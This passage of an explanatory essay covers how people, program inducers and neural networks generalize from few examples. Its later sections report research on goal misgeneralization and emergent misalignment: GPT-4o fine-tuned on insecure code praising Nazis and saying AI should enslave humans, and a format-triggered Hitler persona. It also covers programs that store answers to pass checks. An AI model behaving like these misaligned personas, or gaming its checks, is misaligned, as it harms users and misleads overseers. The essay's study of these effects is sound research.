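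The effect is therefore real, but it depends on which examples people think belong together. It also doesn't prove that people carry out Bayesian inference. *Word learning as category formation* describes a model that also narrows the word's meaning, by strengthening the features shared by examples seen together, without assuming anything about how the examples were chosen.

### Unfamiliar concepts

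Mr. Frog's helpers already knew what dogs and Dalmatians were and only had to attach a new word to one of those categories. *People infer recursive visual concepts from just a few examples* (Lake and Piantadosi, 2019) tested concepts that people were unlikely to have already. Participants saw drawings of "alien crystals" that grow by a short program. At each step, certain line segments sprout a smaller copy of the same pattern, much as a tree branches.

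Thirty people saw a crystal's starting shape and its form after two steps of growth, and half of them also saw the step in between. They then picked the next stage from six pictures. They were right 64.9% of the time, while guessing would give 16.7%. Seeing the extra step made little difference. An image-recognition network trained on 1.2 million photographs was right 4.4% of the time. But people could have taken a shortcut by looking for the picture that contained small copies of the crystal in front of them.

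The shortcut helps less with drawing a crystal's next stage, which Lake and Piantadosi asked another thirty people to do. Each drawing had between 22 and 125 segments, and people had to decide which ones would sprout. Those who had seen every step of growth got the whole drawing right 59.9% of the time. Those who had seen only the starting shape and one grown crystal did so 24.4% of the time, barely more than the 23.1% they could have got by making every segment sprout.

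A Bayesian program-learning model got every crystal right, even from one grown example, when it had enough time to search. When Lake and Piantadosi cut its search short, its accuracy fell to the human level. The model did have the advantage of a programming language with exactly the right building blocks. One grown crystal was therefore enough to identify the rule, and people who failed may not have found it. The intermediate steps probably helped by making the rule easier to find. Failing to find the right hypothesis is different from preferring a wrong one, although both can lead to the same wrong answer.

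### Where people depart from the examples

Zhou, Feinman and Lake (2023), in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning*, studied "alien figures", which consist of one to three simple shapes joined along their edges. People saw between one and six figures with the same name and judged whether new figures should have that name too. The predictions of a Bayesian program-induction model, whose prior was adjusted to fit people's answers, had an average correlation of 0.90 with those answers. Zhou and Lake (2021), in *Flexible Compositional Learning of Structured Visual Concepts*, had reported a correlation of 0.955 for an earlier version of the model.

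People strongly assumed that turning a figure doesn't change its name. To match their answers, the adjusted prior had to give this assumption a probability of 0.999. People held to it even when several examples all had the same orientation, which would suggest that orientation matters. A rough calculation shows why. Each figure could have four orientations, so three examples with the same one favour an orientation-specific concept by 4³, or 64, to 1. But the prior favours the opposite view by 999 to 1, so that view is still favoured by about 16 to 1. After five such examples, the two would be roughly equal.

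This bias usually helps, because a cup on its side is still a cup. But if the teacher meant only upright figures, most people would confidently misgeneralize.

When people made new figures themselves after seeing three figures in three different orientations, they tended to produce the fourth orientation. The model couldn't reproduce this because it treats each example as an independent draw, whereas people seemed to treat the examples as an incomplete set. Adding the missing orientation is sensible if the teacher meant all four, but wrong if she left one out on purpose. In the yes-or-no task, people showed the opposite tendency and were less willing to accept figures that fitted the pattern but contained an unfamiliar shape. How people classify cases may therefore be a poor guide to how they will act on the same examples.

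### Mistakes that people share

The ARC grid puzzles test people on a wider range of rules. LeGris and Vong (2024) gave them to 1,729 people in *H-ARC*, allowing up to three tries at each puzzle. On average, people solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports that they solved only 59.9% of the training puzzles on the first try. Some of those first failures must have been slips in colouring the grid, but many people needed to be told they were wrong before they got the puzzle right.

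Ahn and colleagues chose 75 of the training puzzles and recorded every move people made while solving them. Forty people working under supervision solved about 90% within three tries, and 220 people working online solved about 80%. First-try success online ranged from 12% on the hardest puzzle to 98% on the easiest. People started their answers sooner as the session went on, but their accuracy fell slightly.

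People who got a puzzle wrong often gave the same wrong answer. In one puzzle, the rule was to turn every connected group of fewer than three same-coloured tiles green. Two wrong grids came up repeatedly, and most people who produced them went almost straight to their answer. In another puzzle, about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people got the right answer on the first try, but more people gave one of three common wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues think the examples in such puzzles support a second rule that many people find natural.

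People can therefore share a bias that the puzzle's author doesn't, which makes their mistakes harder to catch. Suppose three in ten people misread a puzzle in the same way. If one person solves it and another checks the answer by solving it independently, both will reach the same wrong answer 9% of the time. If their mistakes were scattered over many different answers, they would almost never agree on a wrong one. A machine that generalized exactly like a person would make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

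Someone can also produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines this problem in people and AI models.

### Help from the teacher

People succeed in these experiments partly because they share concepts with whoever set the task. The students Xu and Tenenbaum tested and the researchers all divide animals into breeds, dogs and animals. Nearly everyone would have guessed wrong if the teacher had used "fep" to mean "Dalmatians and bees". Researchers also tend to test concepts they find natural, which makes people look better at guessing the intended concept than they would if the concepts were chosen at random from all possible ones.

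The other reason people succeed is that they assume a teacher picks examples to help. Xu and Tenenbaum tested this in a second 2007 study. Everyone saw the same three examples of a word, all of the same narrow type. For some people, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. Others saw one example and chose the next two themselves. People who learned from the teacher interpreted the word more narrowly. This fits the size principle, which applies only to examples drawn from the concept, not to a learner's own guesses.

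Xu and Tenenbaum found that people generalize more narrowly from a teacher's examples, but their study included only 14 adults and 24 children. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) repeated it five times. In the first attempt, with 195 adults in the analysis, the difference was 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance, compared with the original estimate of 1.49 for adults. Over all five experiments, people did generalize more narrowly from a teacher's examples, but by much less than in the original study. Shared concepts may therefore explain more of people's success than careful reasoning about the teacher does, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

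Trusting a teacher can also lead children to discover less on their own. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschool children a toy with several functions. Some children saw a knowledgeable teacher demonstrate one function, and others saw an adult discover it apparently by accident. Lewis and Frank report that the children who had been taught discovered fewer of the toy's other functions. These children seem to have assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing.

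Suppose a child thinks at first that the toy is equally likely to have one function or four. If it has four, a good teacher would show only one of them perhaps a tenth of the time. After a lesson on one function, the child should think it about 91% likely that there are no others. If an adult instead stumbles on that function by accident, the odds stay even, because the accident is equally likely in both cases, and the toy is still worth exploring. If the toy does have four functions, the same inference that leads from three Dalmatians to "Dalmatian" leads the child to stop exploring too soon after the lesson. The child reasons well from a false assumption about the teacher, which is a form of misspecification.

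### Examples that nobody chose

When no one is teaching them, people often learn from whatever catches their attention. In 2007, Jane Risen, Thomas Gilovich and David Dunning reported four studies of how people respond when someone from a rare group does something unusual. People spent longer reading about such an act than about the same kind of act by someone from a common group, thought more about why it happened, and remembered it better. In the fourth study, two indirect tests of association suggested that a single example had led people to extend the behaviour to other members of the group. Such tests don't show that people would endorse the stereotype or act on it.

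A Bayesian learner could make the same mistake by misjudging how the example reached it. Suppose 1% of people keep snakes, and someone is considering the stereotype that 20% of a small religious group of a thousand do. If she picks a member at random and finds that he keeps a snake, the odds in favour of the stereotype rise 20-fold. But if she hears about him *because* he keeps a snake, the example is much weaker evidence, since about ten members would keep snakes even at the ordinary rate and she could have heard about any of them. A learner that treats such a story as a random draw would become far too confident in the stereotype from a single example, even though the example is true.

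Learning quickly makes this error more harmful, as it did with the agent that deleted old files. Someone who forms a view of a group from one story has to meet more of its members later to correct it.

### How avoidance protects a false belief

People may never get that correction. In 2018, Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis studied what they called learning traps, which are false beliefs that survive long experience. In the experiments, people repeatedly chose whether to approach or avoid something that could be rewarding or harmful, and they found out which it was only if they approached. Many settled on a rule that used too few of the relevant features, and so avoided things that were safe. Several changes meant to help people escape the trap had limited success.

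Suppose berries make people ill only if they are both red and hairy. Half of all berries are red, half are hairy, and the two features are unrelated. A forager eats a red, hairy berry, falls ill and decides that red berries are harmful. She now avoids half of all berries, although only a quarter are harmful. Every berry she eats from then on is safe, as her rule predicts. Her rule differs from the intended one only on smooth red berries, which she never tries, so further foraging gives her no reason to doubt it.

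The opposite mistake, avoiding too few berries, tends to correct itself. Someone who believes that only *large* red, hairy berries are harmful will eventually eat a small one and find out. The trap is therefore a fairly cautious error, since the forager loses some good food but stays healthy. But the same kind of error may harm other people. Someone who forms a stereotype from one story and then avoids the group misses the experiences that could correct it.

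The trap also complicates Millidge's suggestion that a system unsure whether something is good can safely assume it is bad. Such a system would do less immediate harm, but it would also see fewer of the cases that could show it was wrong. It would need another source of evidence, such as a person who tells it what would have happened if it had acted.

### From dogs to values

None of these experiments tested whether people can learn someone's values from a few examples. Xu and Tenenbaum note that they studied only which objects a word covers, not what people understand about the concept itself or how it relates to other concepts, which may be harder to learn. Knowing which objects count is most of what a learner needs for "Dalmatian", but difficult new cases of "cruel" or "fair" often depend on why the earlier ones counted. A person who has seen three unfair decisions may label similar ones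 correctly and still not know how to judge a case where two kinds of fairness conflict.

Teachers also agree far more about what counts as a dog than about what counts as fair. Where they disagree, a learner can match one teacher's intended concept perfectly and still misgeneralize by another's standard. More examples from the first teacher would make the learner more confident without resolving the disagreement.

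We also don't know how people would do if more depended on their answers. Lake and Piantadosi paid each person $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy, and people who spent longer on the multiple-choice task tended to do better. If high stakes made people take more time, they might learn more reliably. But high stakes also give people a stronger reason to avoid anything that might go wrong, which can keep them from seeing evidence that would correct them.

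People learn their values from far more than three examples. For years, parents, teachers and other children talk to a child about fairness and object when she gets it wrong. An adult who picks up the unwritten rules of a new workplace from two or three incidents is relying on what she learned from such objections as a child.

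## Do programs that fit the examples do what was meant?

Suppose someone types "Ada Lovelace" into a spreadsheet, writes "A.L." next to it, and wants a program inducer to fill in the rest of the column. "Take the first letter of each word" fits this example, and so does "take every capital letter". Most names give the same result under both rules, but "Vincent van Gogh" doesn't.

| Program | Ada Lovelace | Vincent van Gogh | Paul McCartney |
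|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of each word | A.L. | V.v.G. | P.M. |
| Every capital letter | A.L. | V.G. | P.M.C. |
| First letters of the first and last words | A.L. | V.G. | P.M. |
| Always "A.L." | A.L. | A.L. | A.L. |

The fourth program just stores the answer. Even a person might hesitate between the other three, because people abbreviate van Gogh's name in more than one way.

### How a system chooses

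Designers make part of the choice when they pick the system's programming language. If the language has no way to distinguish capitals from small letters, the system can't express the second rule. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) describes a solver for Bongard problems, puzzles in which six pictures on one side follow a rule that the six on the other side don't. Depeweg and colleagues gave the solver a small grammar of shapes, sizes, positions and relations such as "inside". The grammar covered only 39 of the 100 original problems, and the solver found a fitting rule for 35 of those.

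Most systems also penalize length, but a program's length depends on the language too. Suppose a language has 32 building blocks, so that each block in a program adds 5 bits to its length. If the capitals rule takes three blocks and the first-letter rule takes five, the prior favours the capitals rule by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to 1. That preference comes entirely from the designers' choice of blocks. Depeweg and colleagues also rejected any rule that mentions something absent from the pictures, such as "triangles or squares inside circles" when no squares appear.

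A third option is to learn how to rank the programs. Tools such as Excel's Flash Fill have to work from the one or two examples a user is willing to type. Their developers can collect past tasks for which they know the intended program, and adjust a scoring rule until that program scores higher than the others that fit the examples. A language model also provides a ranking. It writes many programs, the system discards those that fail on the examples, and a program that the model writes often is more likely to be chosen.

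A richer language can express more intended rules, but it also contains more wrong programs that fit the examples by accident, which is called overfitting. If a language has N programs of some length, and a wrong one reproduces any given example with probability q, about N·qⁿ wrong programs fit all n examples. With a million programs and a one-in-ten chance, three examples leave about 1,000 wrong programs and six leave about one. With a billion programs, six examples still leave about 1,000. Wrong programs that closely resemble the intended rule, such as the capitals rule, are harder to eliminate because they give a different output for only a few names.

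### How often a fitting program is wrong

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, measured how often programs that fit the examples fail on the test in ARC grid puzzles. They trained a small language model to write Python programs, sampled many for each new puzzle, and kept those that reproduced every example. About 9% of these got the test grid wrong. One counted the purple cells and coloured the shape green for 11 to 20 cells, red for 21 to 30, and orange for more. This rule fits the examples, but the puzzle's author probably didn't intend it.

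About half of these errors came from puzzles on which most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would remove them. Voting doesn't help when most of the programs share the same wrong rule. The rate of unintended rules may be higher than 9%, because a program with the wrong rule can still get a single test grid right.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) gave a stricter test to five newer and much better language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote a program for each of 400 public ARC puzzles, and the researchers ran each program on the original grids and about 300 others that followed the same rule. Depending on the model, 57% to 79% of the programs gave the correct output for every grid, but only 6% to 25% did so on 50 newly written puzzles.

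About 85% of the failed programs produced a wrong grid, and the rest crashed or didn't load. Beger and colleagues didn't separate programs that fitted the examples from those that failed on them too, so these figures give only an upper limit on how often a fitting program was wrong. The models also mostly ran at low effort, and their successors solve much harder puzzles, so the best current models would probably do better.

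People's mistakes on the same kind of puzzle, by contrast, mostly come from programs that don't fit all the examples. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, gave a language model the correct program for a puzzle and someone's wrong answer, and asked it for small edits to the program. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly that wrong answer, and found one for about half of the answers they tried. Of the answers they could reproduce, 1.7% came from programs that fitted all the examples, 20.9% from programs that fitted some, and the rest from programs that fitted none.

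In one puzzle, for instance, every shape should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn red. The most common mistake was to redden the rightmost shape, which is correct in the first two examples and wrong in the third. A program inducer that checks every example would reject this rule, along with nearly all the others that LeGris and colleagues reconstructed. It would still be open to the rare kind of mistake that survives every check. (The reconstruction is uncertain, because several programs often produce the same wrong answer and all of them start from the correct one.)

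The proportion was higher for language models. Rules that fitted every example accounted for 3.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reproduced errors at low effort and 6.7% of those made by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model tested. Qwen made far fewer errors overall, so its higher proportion doesn't mean it adopted such rules more often. If the same proportions held for all wrong answers, such rules would account for about 2.2% of GPT-OSS's answers and 1.3% of Qwen's.

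The study's results are also a reason not to rely on program length alone. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs behind people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. When the researchers used the same procedure to reproduce correct answers, the programs became only 5.2% shorter. The wrong rule was often the simpler one, so a system that penalizes length would have chosen it if the examples hadn't ruled it out.

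### When nobody has stated the rule

All these error rates depend on someone's decision about which rule is correct. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind usually provide the correct outputs but not the rules behind them. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) gives a puzzle in which blue lines extend across the grid and a red box may turn blue. The examples don't show whether the box changes only when a line goes through it or whenever a line touches it. A neural network gave one answer for each reading. Unlike an agent about to delete a file, an ARC solver usually gets two guesses, so it can get full credit for a puzzle like this without settling which rule its author meant.

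Beger and colleagues describe a puzzle with three-by-three grids in which the position of a grey cell sets the colour of its row. Another researcher had extended this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on broadened puzzles like this one, only about 3% passed. They consider that test unfair because the examples give a solver little reason to infer the wider rule. Their objection is reasonable for a benchmark, but a program in everyday use may still have to handle wider grids.

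### Programs that store the answers

The "always A.L." program has real counterparts. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, had language models write thousands of Python programs for each ARC puzzle. Some of these programs checked the grid's size and returned one stored output for a 13-by-13 grid, another for a 17-by-12 grid, and any other grid unchanged. Such a program can get every example right without implementing any part of the rule.

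A strict length penalty would weigh heavily against a program that stores the example outputs. Writing out a 13-by-13 grid in ten colours takes about 561 bits, more than a hundred of the 5-bit blocks above. But length has less influence on which programs a language model tends to write, because the example outputs are already in its prompt and are easy to copy.

These programs also do harm when they are a minority, because Pourcel and colleagues choose an answer by a vote that heavily weights accuracy on the examples. A program that stores the answers scores perfectly on those. They suggest a simple filter that checks whether any of a program's outputs appears word for word in its code. This would catch the stored grids, but it would miss the program that coloured a shape by counting purple cells, which seems just as arbitrary even though it contains no finished grid.

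### Looking for cases where programs disagree

A spreadsheet user usually already has the rest of the column, and the system can use those inputs to compare programs. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) run every program that fits the examples on the remaining inputs. They then ask a language model to pick the right output for an input on which the programs disagree, and they discard the programs that gave a different output.

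To ask fewer questions, the method picks the input that eliminates the most candidates in the worst case. With the four programs in the table, "Grace Hopper" would be a poor choice, because three of them return "G.H." and that answer would eliminate only the program that always returns "A.L.". "Vincent van Gogh" would eliminate at least two programs whatever the answer is. If the answer is "V.G.", asking about "Paul McCartney" distinguishes the two that remain.

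One of their real tasks turns "Conger, Minnesota(MN)" into "State: Minnesota". A program that keeps only the last word before the bracket fits this example, but it turns "Princeton, New Jersey(NJ)" into "State: Jersey". The next table shows how often each approach got every test input right after one example. It includes only tasks for which the system had written both right and wrong programs.

| Tasks | Random fitting program | Language model answers directly | Programs, with questions to the model |
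|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet-style text | 66.6% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Short Python functions | 70.6% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
| One-dimensional grid puzzles | 24.0% | 41.9% | 71.8% |

The gains are smaller when all tasks count, because asking questions can't help if none of the programs is right. With one way of generating programs, success rose from 72.7% to 82.5% on text, from 64.8% to 72.4% on Python and from 23.9% to 37.8% on the puzzles.

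The improvement came from the language model's general knowledge, such as the fact that New Jersey is a state and Jersey isn't, and required no more examples from the user. In effect, the method adds a second prior, which helps to the extent that it corrects the first one's errors. If the same model writes and judges the programs, it may make the same mistake in both steps.

Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in combining methods. They trained one network to write programs and another to predict the output grid directly. Each network failed most of the puzzles the other solved, even when the researchers retrained both from different random starting points. The program-writing network was better at counting and at combining several steps, while the other was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. The two networks had the same architecture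 and trained on the same puzzles, so having to state a rule was itself a source of inductive bias.

### A prior that changes with practice

The examples so far assume that the building blocks stay the same. In *library learning*, a system adds new ones as it solves tasks. The best-known case is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It alternates between two phases:

1. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve its tasks.
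2. In the "sleep" phase, it looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and adds a fragment to its library if this makes the library and solutions shorter overall. It also trains a neural network, partly on tasks it has made up, to guess which blocks a new task will need.

Suppose a system with 32 blocks has often had to extract the first letter of each word, which takes four blocks to write. Storing that fragment as a 33rd block takes about 20 bits and saves about 15 each time it is used, so two uses save more than the storage takes. The first-letter rule for "Ada Lovelace" now takes two blocks instead of five, while the capitals rule still takes three. Under the prior, the first-letter rule is now 33 times as probable as the capitals rule, whereas before the capitals rule was 1,024 times as probable. The system therefore gives a different answer for van Gogh, even though the user's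 example hasn't changed.

This makes the learner more efficient on tasks like those it has practised, and it generalizes better if those tasks came from people with similar intentions. But the library is built from programs that fitted the examples, including any that fitted by accident. If the system had practised on columns of ordinary English names and happened to solve them with the capitals rule, it would have stored a shortcut for capitals and become more likely to choose the wrong rule again. Later systems have made library learning faster. One of them, LILO, has a language model name and document each new block, which at least makes it easier for people to spot a strange one.

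Pourcel and colleagues change the prior without a library, by fine-tuning the language model on programs it has written, including failed ones. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, the one whose outputs are whatever the program produces, so the researchers relabel it and train on it. With this training, their smallest model went from solving 14% of the test puzzles to 36%.

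In the last rounds, the models are trained on the test puzzles without the answers. The system has to select programs by how well they fit the examples and how many other programs agree with them, so it can't distinguish an unintended rule from the intended one if both fit. Training on the selected programs could then make similar unintended rules more likely. Pourcel and colleagues also found that the programs for solved puzzles became less varied from round to round. A system that has learned a wrong rule may therefore have fewer alternatives left when someone corrects it.

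### Knowledge that designers build in

Mitchell argues that program induction methods need "substantial built-in knowledge, structured by humans". People usually supply the building blocks and the grammar, and often the prior. The designers of the Bongard solver chose shapes and relations because they appeared in many of the problems. When a system like this learns a concept from a few examples, some of the credit belongs to designers who had already seen what kind of concept to expect. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how it would generalize in a domain nobody had prepared it for.

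Defenders can reply that a system can learn this knowledge. The handwriting model learned its pen movements from thirty alphabets, although its designers decided that characters consist of strokes. Li and colleagues started with 100 to 160 hand-written puzzle programs, which language models recombined into as many as 400,000 new puzzles. Adding hand-written programs soon stopped helping, but adding generated puzzles continued to help. Pourcel and colleagues used no hand-written solutions or special language, and their five models together solved 52% of the test puzzles.

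The reply is largely right about where the knowledge can come from, though these language models had already learned Python from a great deal of human code. But a learned prior is also harder to inspect for safety. A developer can read a library of a few dozen blocks and notice that it has no way to express "unless somebody still needs the file", but nobody can read a language model's preferences among all possible Python programs this way. The more of its prior a program inducer learns, the more it shares this problem, which is the main disadvantage of gradient-trained networks.

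### What people can learn from reading a program

People can check a short rule such as "powers of two except 32" or "take every capital letter" by reading it. They can also test the capital-letter rule on a list of names that might break it. Longer programs are harder to check. A rule with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations, and one with twenty has more than a million, so a reader has to guess which of them matter.

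Programs written by language models also come with explanations that may be wrong. One program in Li and colleagues' collection fits the examples but is incorrect. Its opening comment describes finding the smallest symmetric shape that could hold all the others, but the code looks for the symmetric shape with the most cells and never checks whether anything fits inside it. A reviewer who relied on the comment would approve a rule that the program doesn't follow.

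A model can write a correct program for a rule and then fail to use the rule itself. Beger and colleagues gave each model other tasks based on the same rule, such as judging whether a new pair of grids followed it. On the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but got one of these other tasks wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. Reading the program is therefore a good safeguard if the system runs that program, but a poor one if the model acts by itself.

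Some concepts may not have a short program. Mitchell's example is "bridge", which people apply to the Golden Gate, a chain of ants, part of a song, and a loan that covers a gap between two payments. A program that listed these uses would be long and would still miss new ones. "Cruel" and "unneeded" are probably more like "bridge" than like "every capital letter".

Li and colleagues suggest building programs from neural-network blocks, which could handle such concepts. A file-deleting agent might then run the one-line program "delete the file if nobody needs it", using a trained network to determine whether anybody does. A reviewer could easily read the program but would still have to find out what the network had learned to count as a need.

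## What do gradient-trained networks learn when the data are ambiguous?

A network trained to recognize unneeded files may instead learn to recognize old ones, and its training score won't show which it learned. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described many cases of this kind as *shortcut learning*. The network relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, like the snow in Barnes's husky photographs. The same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described *underspecification*, in which one training procedure can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in new conditions. The networks may differ only in their random starting weights.

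The usual test misses the problem because its examples come from the same source as the training data. Suppose one husky photograph in 200 shows grass instead of snow. A network that relies on snow to recognize huskies loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy on the huskies in the test, but could still get every husky in a summer park wrong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers also have to study what a network computes internally.

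### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that networks that learn to act have the same problem. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. They trained the agent's network from random weights on 100,000 computer-generated levels, for 200 million time steps. In every level the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin placed at random, it still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

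*CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the experiment, shows that the coin mattered little. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

"Run right" and "run to the wall" also fit all the training levels equally well. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The same training had produced two different unintended rules in two parts of one system. Three other games gave similar results:

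| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | The yellow line is the goal | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

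The keys game is a little different because collecting keys was never worth anything in itself. But keys were scarce in training, so collecting as many as possible nearly always helped.

The CoinRun agent improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. By the rerun's baseline, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in about 44.5% of those levels and lose about 0.9% of its total reward. So a very small loss of reward was enough to change the agent's goal in most cases. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere even when the training coins were spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level. The cheese maze agent needed much more variety, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze.

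"Get the coin" and "run right" fit all 100,000 original levels equally well, so more levels of the same kind would not have helped distinguish between them. Moving the coin in 2,000 of the levels provided examples that did. A network that needs a lot of data can therefore still never see a case that distinguishes between two possible goals.

A person who had played other platform games would probably guess after one level that the goal was to get the coin. This network had started from random weights, so it had no knowledge of other games on which to base that guess.

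### Broad effects of a narrow dataset

Pretraining gives a network knowledge of this kind, so it can learn a new behaviour from relatively little data. It also increases the number of hypotheses the network can learn, including some far broader than its developers intended. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered this by accident at Truthful AI, a nonprofit. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

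The model learned to write insecure code, as the researchers expected. But it also praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and gave dangerous advice to people who had asked about something else. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, a post on later experiments, reports that the experts whom the researchers surveyed before publishing had not expected anything like it.

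Several controls help narrow down the cause. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, and that models trained on only 500 different insecure examples showed little. A model trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, also passed the original tests. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the original insecure-code models did, so the broad misalignment wasn't just a loss of the ability to refuse.

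Some of the strange answers were harmless. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes one in which the model, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, answered that it would make kindness mandatory. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect even with a stricter definition, which counted only answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

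They also showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either right or wrong answers. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong ones. Rewarding a model for bad answers, without showing it any, could have the same effect. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so they concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

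### Why the broad rule is easier to learn

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what may be happening. Suppose there are three hypotheses about the assistant: it is helpful everywhere, harmful only in code, or harmful everywhere. Their prior weights are 1,000,000, 4 and 1, respectively. Suppose also that either harmful assistant is ten times as likely as the helpful one to write a security flaw without mentioning it.

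| Insecure examples | Helpful everywhere | Harmful only in code | Harmful everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| 6 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 80% | 20% |

The examples soon rule out the helpful assistant, but both harmful assistants would write the same code, so the ratio between them stays at four to one. General misalignment therefore grows with the number of examples and then levels off. Real fine-tuning takes far more examples than this, and a network doesn't hold three distinct hypotheses. Still, this account fits the teaching control, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it.

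It is harder to explain why "harmful everywhere" has so much prior weight compared with "harmful only in code". Evans's best guess, given in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, is that fine-tuning may change the character of the assistant that the model plays. Pretraining text contains hardly any characters who would sabotage Python code but be kind and honest about everything else, while generally bad characters are much more common. Evans also said that nobody has a full explanation, because networks can learn very specific behaviours.

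Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning rate schedule (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). None of their schedules gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss. They tested one model on one dataset of risky financial advice, so other methods might still find a narrow solution.

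Evidence from inside the networks supports Evans's guess about characters. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them less misaligned. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same with four openly available models and raised misalignment to as much as 62%.

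Vetter and colleagues also traced these features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents themselves didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. This may be because the training has to change how the assistant itself behaves.

### Ninety harmless facts

Evans's group also produced misalignment without any bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The answers never named Hitler, and the researchers left out politics. Afterwards the model could say its name was Hitler and express his political views.

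The 90 questions had also asked for answers in an unusual format, and the new identity appeared only when a question asked for that format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that, when asked for the format, models trained this way called themselves Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers 11% of the time.

Ninety facts are more than enough to identify one person. If one person in ten would give each answer, and the answers are independent, ten answers narrow eight billion people down to about one. The model correctly guessed that the answers were Hitler's, but it misgeneralized by going from his taste in music to his politics. A historian could identify Hitler from the same list without adopting his views, but fine-tuning changes how the model itself answers.

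This weakens the argument that small datasets are safer because people can check them, since each of the 90 answers looks harmless by itself. Evans acknowledged that someone who read the answers together might recognize such a famous person. But the method also worked with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text, and a reviewer might not recognize those.

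### Characters or distance from the data?

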